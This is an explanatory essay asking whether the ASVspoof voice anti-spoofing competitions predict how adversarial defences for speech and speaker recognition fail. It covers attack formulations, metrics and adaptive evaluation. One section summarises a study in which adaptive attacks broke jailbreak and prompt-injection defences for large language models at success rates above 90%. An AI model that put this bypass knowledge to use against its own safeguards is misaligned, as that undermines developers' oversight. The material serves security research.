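# Does the ASVspoof record predict how adversarial defences for voice systems fail?

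## Voice systems, the attacks on them, and how protection is measured

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions, begun in 2015, in which research teams build software that tells genuine human speech from fakes. The name combines ASV, short for automatic speaker verification, with spoofing, which means fooling such a system with a false voice. The organisers provide recordings for training, keep others back for the test, and rank the entries by their errors. Over five editions, the entries have tended to do well on fakes like those in the training data and worse on unfamiliar ones. Meanwhile, researchers have built defences for voice systems against adversarial examples, which are recordings that an attacker has altered by a small, calculated change so that a machine gets them wrong. Judging whether the competition record predicts how those defences fail takes some knowledge of the systems,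 the attacks, and how researchers measure protection.

### Recognising words and recognising people

Speech recognition turns speech into text. Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, for example when a bank lets callers log in by voice. Speaker identification picks the speaker from a list. Speaker recognition covers both verification and identification.

Voice systems share much of their machinery. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe the usual pipeline in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on these systems. Software filters the recording, cuts it into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and reduces each frame to a few numbers that describe its mix of frequencies, weighted roughly as the ear would weigh them. A neural network then processes these numbers. In speech recognition, the network gives a probability for each possible character in every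 frame, and a decoder searches for the text that fits best, so that a raw string like "ll-ok-kk" comes out as "lock". Speaker systems have no decoder because the network's output already concerns the speaker.

Verification needs one more step, enrolment. Engineers first train a model on thousands of speakers to map any voice to a list of numbers, called an embedding (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*). A new customer then records a few phrases, and the system stores their embedding. When someone later claims to be that customer, the system computes a similarity score between the new embedding and the stored one, and accepts the caller if the score passes a threshold. Identification compares the new embedding with those of everyone enrolled, and open-set identification can also conclude that the speaker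 is not enrolled. Chen and colleagues warn against applying findings from speech recognition to speaker recognition without new tests, because speech recognition tries to ignore who is talking, while speaker recognition treats the words as noise.

### Where a countermeasure sits

Engineers train a verifier to tell the claimed person from other people, not from clones of that person, so it will tend to accept a good clone. In the worst case, where the fake is as convincing as the real voice, a verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine customers will accept 99% of the fakes (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *t-DCF*).

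Voice systems therefore add a second detector, the countermeasure, which ignores the speaker's identity and separates bona fide speech (genuine recorded human speech) from spoofed speech. It can run before, after or in parallel with the verifier. In every case the caller gets in only if both detectors accept, so the system also rejects more genuine callers. If the two detectors are independent, and the countermeasure wrongly rejects 2% of genuine callers and the verifier 1%, together they reject 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or just under 3%.

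### Spoofing

*ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to fake a voice. An impersonator can imitate the victim, which takes rare skill and has drawn little research. An attacker can replay a recording of the victim. Text-to-speech software can read out any sentence in the victim's voice, and voice conversion can change someone else's speech into the victim's voice while keeping the words. Both kinds of software typically end in a vocoder, the component that produces the waveform, and vocoders tend to leave small traces that a countermeasure can detect. Replay also leaves traces, from the loudspeaker and the room.

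The attacker's route into the system also matters. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes logical access, where the attacker feeds the fake straight into the system, from physical access, where a microphone picks it up in a room. *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* (Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues) notes that no method could tell a genuine recording from a bit-for-bit digital copy injected past the microphone. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that current software can clone a voice from only a few seconds of the victim's speech, and that listeners can no longer tell the clone from the real voice.

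### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example starts from an ordinary recording. Write x for the audio, f for the model, and t for the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) = t, with size(d) ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit that keeps the change quiet enough for a listener to miss or ignore. With a speech recogniser, t might be the word "open" when the speaker said "lock". With a verifier, the attacker wants a similarity score above the threshold for somebody else's account. An attack with a chosen t is targeted; an untargeted attack settles for any wrong output.

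In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how to find d for DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. They had full access to the network's internals, which is called a white-box setting. (In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit audio and see the answers.) Their procedure measures how far the network is from transcribing x + d as t, using the same error measure such networks are trained with, and then adjusts every sample of d slightly to reduce the error. It also caps the loudness of d, lowering the cap after each success until it finds no solution.

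They tried this on 100 recordings with ten random target sentences each and counted a success only when the transcript matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The change was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its loudest sample was about a thirty-fifth as large as the recording's. Each example took about an hour to make on a single graphics card. The audio files went directly into the network, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between, which made the attacker's job easier.

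A spoof works because the whole recording resembles the victim, whereas the change d need not resemble anything, since the attacker computes it from the model's responses. An attacker can also combine the two. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset whose makers passed some of the synthetic voices through two adversarial filters. Malafide degrades the countermeasure, and Malacopula makes the fake more convincing to the verifier.

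### Four families of defence

An adversarial defence tries to keep a speech or speaker recogniser correct on adversarial audio, or to flag that audio. Researchers have tried four broad approaches.

Input transformation applies an ordinary operation to every recording, such as rounding the samples, smoothing the waveform or compressing the file, to try to remove the attacker's delicate change while preserving the speech. Chen and colleagues compare 22 of these transformations. Detection leaves the recording as it is and looks for signs of tampering, for instance by transcribing it before and after a transformation and distrusting it if the two texts differ widely. Purification passes the audio through a generative model of clean speech, which rebuilds the recording, ideally without the attacker's change. AudioPure, a 2023 system that *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists among the defences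 for speech recognisers, uses purification. Purification and transformation overlap, because compression with a trained neural network does some of both.

Adversarial training, the fourth approach, changes the model itself: engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. In symbols, they choose the model's parameters θ to minimise

the average over recordings of [ the maximum over allowed d of loss(θ, x + d, y) ],

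where y is the correct output and the loss measures how wrong the model is. The inner maximum plays the attacker, who picks the worst change for each recording, and the outer average is ordinary training.

Among adversarial defences, detection is the most similar to an ASVspoof countermeasure, because both sort incoming audio into acceptable and suspect. Abdullah and colleagues point out that liveness detection, which decides whether a sound came from a human mouth or a loudspeaker, can also catch adversarial examples played aloud in a room.

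### Unseen attacks and adaptive attacks

The comparison between the two records depends on the difference between unseen and adaptive attacks. An unseen attack uses a method with no examples in the data used to build the protection, while an adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence the attacker knows.

Suppose a company trains a countermeasure on the output of ten speech synthesisers, and an eleventh appears later. The new synthesiser's output is unseen, but its engineers wanted natural-sounding speech and had probably never heard of the countermeasure, so if the countermeasure misses the new voices, nobody planned it. If a fraudster instead gets a copy of the countermeasure and adjusts fakes from one of the original ten synthesisers until they score above the threshold, the attack is adaptive, even though its synthesiser was in the training data.

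The same is true of adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every audio sample to the nearest multiple of 256. If an attacker who doesn't know about the rounding raises a sample from 1,000 to 1,100, the change disappears because both values round to 1,024. An attacker who knows the step size can raise the sample to 1,200 instead, which rounds to 1,280, so the defence increases the change from 200 to 256. A test with only the first attacker would make the rounding look excellent. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defence separately. An attacker can have the full model without knowing about the defence, or know every setting of the defence but see only the model's outputs.

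Some attackers have partial knowledge of the system they target. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers trained surrogate detectors to stand in for the systems that competitors would later build. The people who supplied the fake voices could query these surrogates and tune their synthesisers against them. They knew what sort of detector to expect but had no access to the entries. In earlier editions, according to the 2024 overview by Wang and colleagues, the organisers only checked that the fakes fooled a verifier.

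### The equal error rate, worked through

A countermeasure gives every recording a score, and a high score means the recording is probably genuine. Recordings that score above a chosen threshold are accepted. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) defines the miss rate as the share of genuine recordings that score at or below the threshold, and the false alarm rate as the share of spoofed recordings that score above it and are therefore accepted as genuine. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

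Here are twenty invented scores:

- Genuine: 4.0, 3.6, 3.1, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 0.9, 0.2
- Spoofed: 1.2, 0.6, −0.1, −0.4, −0.5, −0.9, −1.3, −1.8, −2.4, −3.0

At a threshold of 0.7, one genuine recording (0.2) falls below the threshold and one spoof (1.2) lands above it, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 10%, and the EER is 10%. In real data the two rates rarely match exactly. For example, without the lowest-scoring spoof, the false alarm rate would move in ninths and the miss rate in tenths, so they could be equal only at 0% or 100%. In such cases, evaluators interpolate between the nearest points.

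The EER also depends on how scores are combined across attacks. In 2015 the organisers computed an EER for each attack and averaged them, which in effect gave every attack its own threshold. In 2017 they pooled all the scores, so one threshold applied to every kind of replay. Pooling raises the EER of a detector whose scores shift between conditions.

### Why minDCF and actDCF can differ

The EER gives both errors equal weight, and it relies on a threshold that the evaluator finds after looking at the answers. A bank has neither luxury. For ASVspoof 5 the organisers therefore replaced it, as the main measure for stand-alone detectors, with a detection cost function:

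DCF = β × miss rate + false alarm rate

The weight β combines the cost of each error with how often each kind of recording turns up. The organisers set the cost of rejecting a genuine speaker at 1, the cost of accepting a spoof at 10, and the proportion of spoofs at 5%. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as spoofs, and β = (1/10) × 19 = 1.9. A system that accepts everything scores 1.0, so a detector that scores higher is worse than having no detector.

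minDCF is the lowest cost at any threshold, which the evaluator finds with the answers in hand. actDCF is the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, −log β, or about −0.64. That figure follows from the costs if the scores are log-likelihood ratios, meaning that a score of s says the recording is eˢ times as probable from a genuine speaker as from a spoofing system. Accepting is then the cheaper choice whenever this ratio exceeds 1/β. Put less formally, fakes are rare, so the system should let a recording through unless it looks at least 1.9 times as likely to be fake as genuine.

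Applied to the same twenty scores:

| Threshold | Genuine rejected | Spoofs accepted | DCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.64 (fixed beforehand) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.0 (best found afterwards) | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 (the EER threshold) | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.29 |
| 1.3 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.38 |

The minDCF is 0.20 and the actDCF is 0.50. The detector ranks the recordings fairly well, but its scores run too high, so the agreed threshold lets in half of the fakes. Subtracting 0.7 from every score lowers the actDCF to 0.20 without changing the ranking, the EER or the minDCF. Specialists call the ability to rank recordings correctly discrimination, and the fit between the scores and the threshold calibration. Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 evaluation, regard calibration as the easier of the two to repair, since a simple correction to the scores may be enough without a new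 model. However, someone has to choose the correction before the attacks arrive, and choosing it well takes recordings that resemble those attacks.

Two further measures take the verifier into account. The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) penalises the errors of the countermeasure and verifier together, so a fake that gets past the countermeasure adds little to the penalty if it sounds so unlike the victim that the verifier rejects it anyway. The a-DCF is a similar measure for systems that give a single combined score.

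Researchers who study adversarial defences usually report the attacker's success rate or the model's remaining accuracy, along with the loudness of the change to the audio and the computing time it took. These figures are harder to compare than ASVspoof scores, which are averaged over the same fixed set of recordings for every entrant, because success under attack depends on how hard and how cleverly the attacker searched for a change that works.

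### The five editions

| Edition | Fakes to detect | Test conditions | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion | Clean speech; five of ten attack algorithms absent from training | EER, averaged over attacks |
| 2017 | Replay | Real replays through many devices and in many rooms | EER, pooled |
| 2019 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion (logical access); replay (physical access) | Clean speech; 11 of 13 logical-access attacks in the test absent from training; simulated rooms for replay | t-DCF |
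| 2021 | As in 2019, plus deepfakes posted online | Telephone and internet-call channels; real rooms; compressed audio from several sources | t-DCF; EER for deepfakes |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Text-to-speech and voice conversion, some with adversarial filters | Almost 2,000 speakers on their own equipment; old and neural compression; all test attacks absent from training | minDCF; a-DCF for systems that include a verifier |

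In 2015 and 2019, the unfamiliar part of the test was mainly the algorithm behind the fake speech. In 2021 the organisers released no new training data, so teams trained on the clean 2019 recordings and were tested on speech affected by phone lines and compression. For replay attacks, teams had to train on simulated rooms and were tested in real ones. Liu and colleagues explain that the test changed because the earlier speech was unrealistically clean and each earlier test set came from the same source collection as its training set, so success on those tests might not carry over to ordinary use.

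ASVspoof 5 also split the contest by training data. Under the closed condition, entrants to the stand-alone detection track could use only the recordings supplied. The open condition allowed outside data and foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on many hours of speech. The organisers banned any overlap with the speakers or utterances used to create the test set, which ruled out models pre-trained on LibriLight, a large public speech collection that includes some of the test speakers.

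## Three answers to whether the record predicts failure

Countermeasures have done well on familiar fakes and badly on new ones, so one might expect adversarial defences to do the same. How far that expectation is justified depends on what the ASVspoof record is used to predict, because it may predict some things better than others.

### What the record might predict

The least ambitious prediction is only that a defence will do worse against later attackers than its published score suggests, not how much worse. ASVspoof could support this even without any adversarial examples, because the prediction is about how people test detectors. But adversarial defences already have a long history of failures, so ASVspoof deserves credit only if it adds to what that history shows.

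A more useful prediction would name the kind of attack that will break a defence, so that engineers could prepare for it. Even within spoofing, the record has been a poor guide to this. Wang and colleagues found that under the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the fakes hardest to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the easiest came from two recent voice-cloning systems. Under the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect.

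The hardest thing to predict is how much a defence's performance will drop. A bank that reads of a 2% success rate for attackers needs to know whether determined attackers will reach 10% or 95%. Predicting this requires a consistent relation between how much performance countermeasures lose on unseen attacks and how much adversarial defences lose on adaptive ones. Since an attacker's success rate, unlike an EER, depends on effort, at best one could check whether the kinds of detector that lose most in one setting also lose most in the other.

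### Yes: both fields test against a fixed list

ASVspoof's organisers choose the attacks, generate the recordings and freeze the collection, so no attack changes in response to a competitor's entry. Developers of adversarial defences have often done much the same. They generate adversarial examples with a published method, apply the defence, and count how many examples still work. In both fields the score measures performance on a fixed set of attacks, but readers take it as performance against attackers who can adapt. On this view, disappointing results in one field do predict disappointing results in the other.

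The case against fixed lists comes mainly from research on images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because a developer has to show that no attack succeeds, and a single success refutes the claim. Random testing cannot show this. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for that input. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to attack their own defence as hard as they can, and to assume that the attacker knows everything about it except secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. Cryptographers have made that assumption since the nineteenth century. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility". They also hold that an attack does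 not refute the developers' claim if it changes the input by more than the developers claimed to withstand.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already shown that weak tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the model's error fastest. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed that they would hold against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient. Some included a step without a usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed with every run, or passed the input through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Inputs that fooled the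 models still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them.

Attackers can approximate a gradient that a defence hides. If a step in the defence leaves the input almost unchanged, for example, an attacker can run the step as normal and then compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. With techniques of this kind, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly. Four of the seven, when used on their own, had 0% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, which does not hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on a set of small images.

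Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that nearly all new defences were being tested against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They chose thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and defeated every one. No single method worked on all thirteen. Developers commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. An attack reused this way is another fixed test, even if it was adaptive when first built. One of the thirteen defences, Temporal Dependency, was designed to detect adversarial examples aimed at speech recognisers.

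Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later tested the same argument on text. *The Attacker Moves Second* examines twelve defences for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to produce content that its developer has forbidden. Others aim to stop prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or message hijacks a model that reads it. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with fixed collections of known attack prompts or with general-purpose searches that used little computing time.

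Nasr and colleagues replaced those tests with a loop that proposes an attack, scores the result against the defended model, and uses the score to improve the next proposal. They did this in four ways: following gradients, training a language model by trial and error to write attacks, evolving a population of prompts, and holding an online contest in which more than 500 people took part. For each defence, they used whichever method they thought most likely to work, with few limits on computing.

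| How the defence works | Defence | Attacker's success rate with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% on fixed attacks) |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% on fixed attacks) |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
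| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker does not know | MELON | 76%, or 95% once the attacker knew the design |
| Hidden check that the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

In the human contest, at least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the fixed attacks failed in all of them. The automated search had a 69% success rate on a subset of the scenarios.

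This is about as strong as such evidence gets on the direction of the change, but it is discouraging about predicting the size. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public collections are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, so a good published score may be a poor guide to how far a defence's performance will fall. In the MELON result, repeated attempts with feedback were enough for a 76% success rate, and knowledge of the design added another 19 percentage points.

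The study is less direct evidence about voice systems. The human contest has no real counterpart in audio, because people can write persuasive sentences but cannot write adversarial changes to a waveform by hand. The researchers also matched the attack to each defence and used ample resources, so their rates describe what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often ordinary attackers will succeed. Chen and colleagues did find a similar gap in the voice field, however. Earlier researchers had tested five input transformations and two kinds of adversarial training for speaker recognition against only a few non-adaptive attacks, and most of the transformations stopped working once the attacks took account of them.

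One reason against treating the two fields' tests as alike is that ASVspoof competitors do not know which attacks the test contains, whereas developers who test their own defence also choose the attacks. Choosing the attacks themselves can hide the kind of drop in performance that ASVspoof is designed to reveal.

### No: the causes differ

A countermeasure fails on a new synthesiser because the recordings differ from its training data, whereas an adversarial attacker searches for the input that one particular model handles worst. If the next attack depends on the next model, no list of earlier attacks can predict it, and a competition that relies on such lists is of little use for predicting how adversarial defences will fail.

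Countermeasures can also look for the traces that synthesisers leave, but adversarial examples may not contain such traces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images and concluded that the properties developers believed intrinsic to such images were not intrinsic. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

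Adversarial examples for voice systems have also tended to work on only one model. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues separately trained copies of the same system with the same data, settings and random starting point, and found that an example optimised against one copy was extremely unlikely to fool another. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) report that optimised attacks often succeed more than 95% of the time on digital files, but usually require full access to the model and often fail when played aloud. They also report that cloned voices require no knowledge of the system and lose less of their effectiveness when played through a loudspeaker.

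### Tramèr's argument about detection

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a tampered recording is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector may refuse to answer.

A system that identifies speakers but may refuse a recording is robust at distance ε on a given recording if it names the right speaker for the unaltered version and, for every altered version within ε, either names the right speaker or refuses. One can turn any such system into an ordinary classifier, which must always name a speaker, and that classifier will be right for every altered version within ε/2.

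Suppose ε is 10 on some scale, x is an untouched recording of Anna, and an attacker submits a version y at a distance of 4 from x.

1. If the detector names a speaker for y, the classifier repeats the name. It must be Anna, because y lies within 10 of x.
2. If the detector refuses y, the classifier searches all recordings within 5 of y for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is only 4 away.
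3. Every recording in that search lies at most 4 + 5 = 9 from x, so the detector either refuses it or names Anna. Whichever accepted recording the classifier finds, the answer is Anna.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

Nobody could run this classifier, because the search would take far too long with a neural network, but it is useful for checking whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites growing evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim about a detector should therefore surprise us as much as the classifier it implies. For example, a detector that withstands changes of up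 to 8/255 of the brightness range on 90% of images implies a classifier that withstands 4/255 on 90%. The best known classifier at the time did so on about 79% of the same images. Of the fourteen published detectors Tramèr checked, twelve implied classifiers far more robust than any in existence. Other researchers had by then re-tested many of the fourteen and broken them completely.

The proof holds for any measure of distance, so it covers audio as well as images. It does not apply to a countermeasure's EER, because EER is an average over recordings and does not guarantee anything about every recording within some distance of a genuine one. The proof also means that anyone who doubts a published adversarial detector can compare it with the best robust classifier for the same task, which is a better benchmark than ASVspoof. But the definition assumes an attacker who finds a damaging change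 whenever one exists. A detector that only has to stop the changes people have the resources to look for might be useful without meeting that definition.

### Where the causes overlap

Unfamiliar data and deliberate search are harder to separate than the different-causes answer requires. In *FoeGlass*, Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues (2026) searched the output of individual speech synthesisers for recordings that countermeasures would accept as genuine, without altering the audio afterwards. One of these synthesisers, VITS, had supplied part of the ASVspoof 5 training data. A countermeasure trained on that data missed 0.35% of the VITS recordings in ASVspoof 5, 17% of a fresh batch made without any search, and 81% of the recordings found by the search. The first rise shows that unfamiliar recordings can increase the miss rate even when the synthesiser is familiar, and the second comes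 from searching.

The researchers tested three more countermeasures trained on ASVspoof 5. All four had missed less than 0.4% of the VITS recordings in the dataset, but after the search their miss rates ranged from 10% to 93%. No one could have predicted the size of those increases from the original scores.

Some failures of this kind are easy to repair. According to *Spoofing attack augmentation* (2023), small changes to a known attack algorithm helped it evade three countermeasures, especially the older RawNet2. After training on several versions of the algorithm, two of the countermeasures had EERs at or near zero on versions absent from their training data. RawNet2's EER fell to 1.79% overall, but it remained vulnerable to some versions. The original failures seem to come from too little variety in the training data, which fits the different-causes answer's account of spoofing.

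However, spoofers sometimes take countermeasures into account. *Malafide* (Panariello et al., 2023) describes a field in which attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Seven of the sixteen attacks in the ASVspoof 5 test were adversarial, a first for the series. The different-causes answer therefore fits the early editions better than the latest one.

### The record is out of date

Until ASVspoof 5, competitors could train only on data that the organisers specified, and Wang and colleagues trace the speech in all the earlier databases to about 100 speakers in studio conditions. Much of the record therefore describes small models with narrow training data. Developers now often start from foundation models, so a forecast based on the old detectors may concern systems that few people would build today. Pre-trained models transfer better, although *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company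 paper, still reports EERs of roughly 19% to 39% on newer collections for detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019.

There is some reason to hope for similar gains against adversarial examples, because if a shortage of data limits robustness, a model trained on far more speech should be harder to attack. But the evidence for that premise comes from image classifiers, and results from Nasr and colleagues give a reason for doubt. The language models in their study were trained on enormous amounts of text, and three of the four separate detectors were pre-trained language models that developers had adapted with examples of harmless prompts and known attacks. Adaptive attacks got past two of those three detectors more than 90% of the time and the third 71% of the time. An open-condition countermeasure is built in much the same way as these detectors, with speech in place of text.

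Taken alone, the out-of-date answer lowers confidence in forecasts based on the older editions without providing a replacement. It supports a forecast of its own only if broader training helps against both unseen and adaptive attacks.

### Who makes the comparison

Few researchers address the comparison directly. The clearest statement is in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), an overview of attacks on speaker verification. It says that most defences learn to resist a particular kind of attack and may work less well when the attacker changes the settings. It adds that the spoofing challenges had already met the problem of unknown attacks. This outlines the fixed-list answer, but only as a remark in a discussion. The overview also warns that studies of adversarial attacks differ too much in their systems, data and measures for anyone to compare their results.

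Kamel and colleagues compare adversarial and cloned-voice attacks and mostly stress the differences, so their view is closer to the different-causes answer. But like the advocates of adaptive testing, they report that a countermeasure collapses once an attacker optimises against it. Their figures come from studies with different data and measures, and they did not re-run the attacks under common conditions. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) treats unseen spoofing methods and adversarial attacks as a single robustness problem and proposes one form of adversarial training for both, which assumes that the two are connected.

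The rest is inference from claims about one field. Athalye, Carlini, Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues studied adaptive evaluation of defences against adversarial inputs, nearly all of them for images or text, and the yes answer extends their work to ASVspoof. Tramèr's proof is about adversarial examples, so applying it to spoofing is also an inference. Abdullah and colleagues are comparing voice systems with image classifiers when they argue that voice systems are different. The out-of-date answer applies results for spoofing detection to adversarial defences.

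No published study appears to test the forecast itself. A proper test would take a set of detectors, measure what each loses on unseen spoofing attacks, attack each one adaptively with equal effort, and check whether the two rankings agree. The nearest thing is *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), which reproduces the ASVspoof design inside the adversarial field. Its detector is a separate network that learns to tell adversarial recordings from ordinary ones. The researchers then changed the attacks in two ways. When the examples came from attacks on a verifier that was absent from training, the detector's EER worsened by at most 6.27%. When they came from an unfamiliar method of computing the change, the EER worsened by as much as 50.37%. (A detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%.)

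An adversarial defence can thus fail as a countermeasure does, on a new method that was not designed to defeat it. The experiment did not include an attack on the detector itself, so it cannot show whether a detector that loses little performance on unfamiliar methods also loses little under adaptive attack.

### Four points in dispute

The three answers lead to different expectations on four points, which researchers can examine separately.

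| Point in dispute | Both fields use fixed lists | The causes differ | The record is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the ASVspoof failures | Detectors fitted to a short list of attacks | Test data unlike the training data | Small models and narrow training data |
| Whether adversarial defences failed for the same reason | Yes | No, attackers searched for each model's worst input | Partly, where those models were also small |
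| Whether the two kinds of robustness go together in one detector | Often, since fitting to a list harms both | No | Yes |
| Whether broader training repairs both | No, a longer list is still a list | It repairs spoofing detection only | Yes |

The countermeasures may have learned shortcuts, such as the length of the silence in a recording, which would be a problem for all three answers. Some of the ASVspoof failures would then result from how the organisers made the datasets and would provide little information about attacks of any kind.

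The useful evidence about adversarial defences is how they failed. A defence that fails against an unfamiliar attack that was not adapted to it resembles the ASVspoof countermeasures. But if a defence withstands every such attack and fails only against a search aimed at it, the ASVspoof record would not have warned of the failure.

Finding out whether the two kinds of robustness go together requires measuring both on the same detector. A countermeasure might handle a new synthesiser because it has learned general features of genuine speech, but an attacker might still find small changes that imitate those features. Another might resist small changes to the waveform because its training included them, but miss a synthesiser that leaves different traces. In either case, the fixed-list answer could still be right about testing, but ASVspoof scores couldn't be used to choose a detector for its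 resistance to adversarial examples.

Broader training offers the sharpest test, because its effects should differ under each answer. If a foundation model makes fewer errors on new synthesisers but adaptive attacks succeed as often as before, the result favours the different-causes answer. If the model also resists adaptive attacks better, the older record loses much of its value as a forecast. Scores could also improve on every published collection and then fall when new attacks arrive, as the fixed-list answer predicts.

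## What attacks missing from training did to ASVspoof detectors

In the 2015 and 2019 tests of synthetic and converted speech, the better entrants caught most unfamiliar attacks about as often as familiar ones, but failed badly on one or two. If they had simply fit the attacks they trained on, every unfamiliar attack should have caused trouble. Replay detectors lost far more accuracy, and in nearly all conditions.

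### The ten attacks of 2015

*ASVspoof* (Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2016) describes each attack in the first edition. Specialists in speech synthesis and voice conversion supplied the attacks. Entrants trained their systems on genuine speech and five attacks from 25 speakers, then tuned them on the same five attacks from another 35. The test added five new attacks and used 46 new speakers. All the genuine speech came from a single room built to absorb echoes, so the recording conditions hardly varied.

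| Attack | Method | How it produced the waveform | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | Two simple voice conversion methods | STRAIGHT vocoder | Yes |
| S3, S4 | One speech synthesiser, adapted to the victim with 20 or 40 sentences | STRAIGHT vocoder | Yes |
| S5 | Voice conversion with a free toolkit | MLSA vocoder | Yes |
| S6 to S9 | Four more advanced voice conversion methods | STRAIGHT vocoder | No |
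| S10 | Speech synthesis with the free program MaryTTS | Joined fragments of recorded speech | No |

S6 to S9 were new programs, but they shared a vocoder with four of the five training attacks. S10 used no vocoder. It used MaryTTS to cut recordings of the victim into pieces, each running from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next, and join them into new sentences. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) traces this technique to the 1980s. S10 also fooled a speaker verifier more than any other attack, raising the verifier's EER from about 2% to 44% for women and 51% for men.

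Of the sixteen teams that entered, twelve had an average EER below 1% on the five known attacks, and eleven of those twelve also stayed below 1% on S6 to S9. On S10, the lowest EER was 8.49%, and thirteen teams had EERs above 25%.

### How one attack reversed the ranking

The organisers ranked entries by the average of their ten EERs, one for each attack. System D was the best of all on the known attacks, with an average of 0.003%, and its average on S6 to S9 was also 0.003%. On S10 its EER was 26.142%. Its final score was therefore

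(5 × 0.003 + 4 × 0.003 + 26.142) / 10 = 2.617%.

System A was much weaker on the nine attacks that used vocoders, but better on S10:

(5 × 0.408 + 4 × 0.394 + 8.490) / 10 = 1.211%.

System A won the competition, and System D came fourth. S10 contributes 99.9% of D's score and 70% of A's.

| System | Known attacks (S1–S5) | S6–S9 | S10 | Average | Rank on known attacks | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
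| A | 0.408% | 0.394% | 8.490% | 1.211% | 10 | 1 |
| B | 0.008% | 0.009% | 19.571% | 1.965% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.003% | 0.003% | 26.142% | 2.617% | 1 | 4 |
| I | 0.005% | 0.839% | 32.651% | 3.726% | 2 | 9 |
| J | 0.025% | 0.033% | 40.708% | 4.097% | 4 | 10 |
| M | 8.528% | 17.423% | 31.574% | 14.391% | 14 | 13 |

If the organisers had left S10, an old synthesiser, out of the average, System D would have come first and System A, the winner, eleventh. Scores on known attacks also did little to predict results on S10. System J made hardly any errors on known attacks and System M made hundreds of times as many, yet M did better on S10.

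The choice of sound measurements probably mattered more than the type of model, and nobody could have picked the right measurements from the training data. System A, the winner, used Gaussian mixture models, which describe the typical spread of sound measurements in genuine and in spoofed speech and then compare how well each description fits a recording. System D averaged seven neural networks that learned the boundary between the two classes directly. Wu and colleagues cite a later comparison in which models of System A's kind did worse on the tuning data and better on the test, especially on unknown attacks. But Systems E, I and K also used Gaussian mixture models, and their EERs on S10 were 26%, 33% and 44%.

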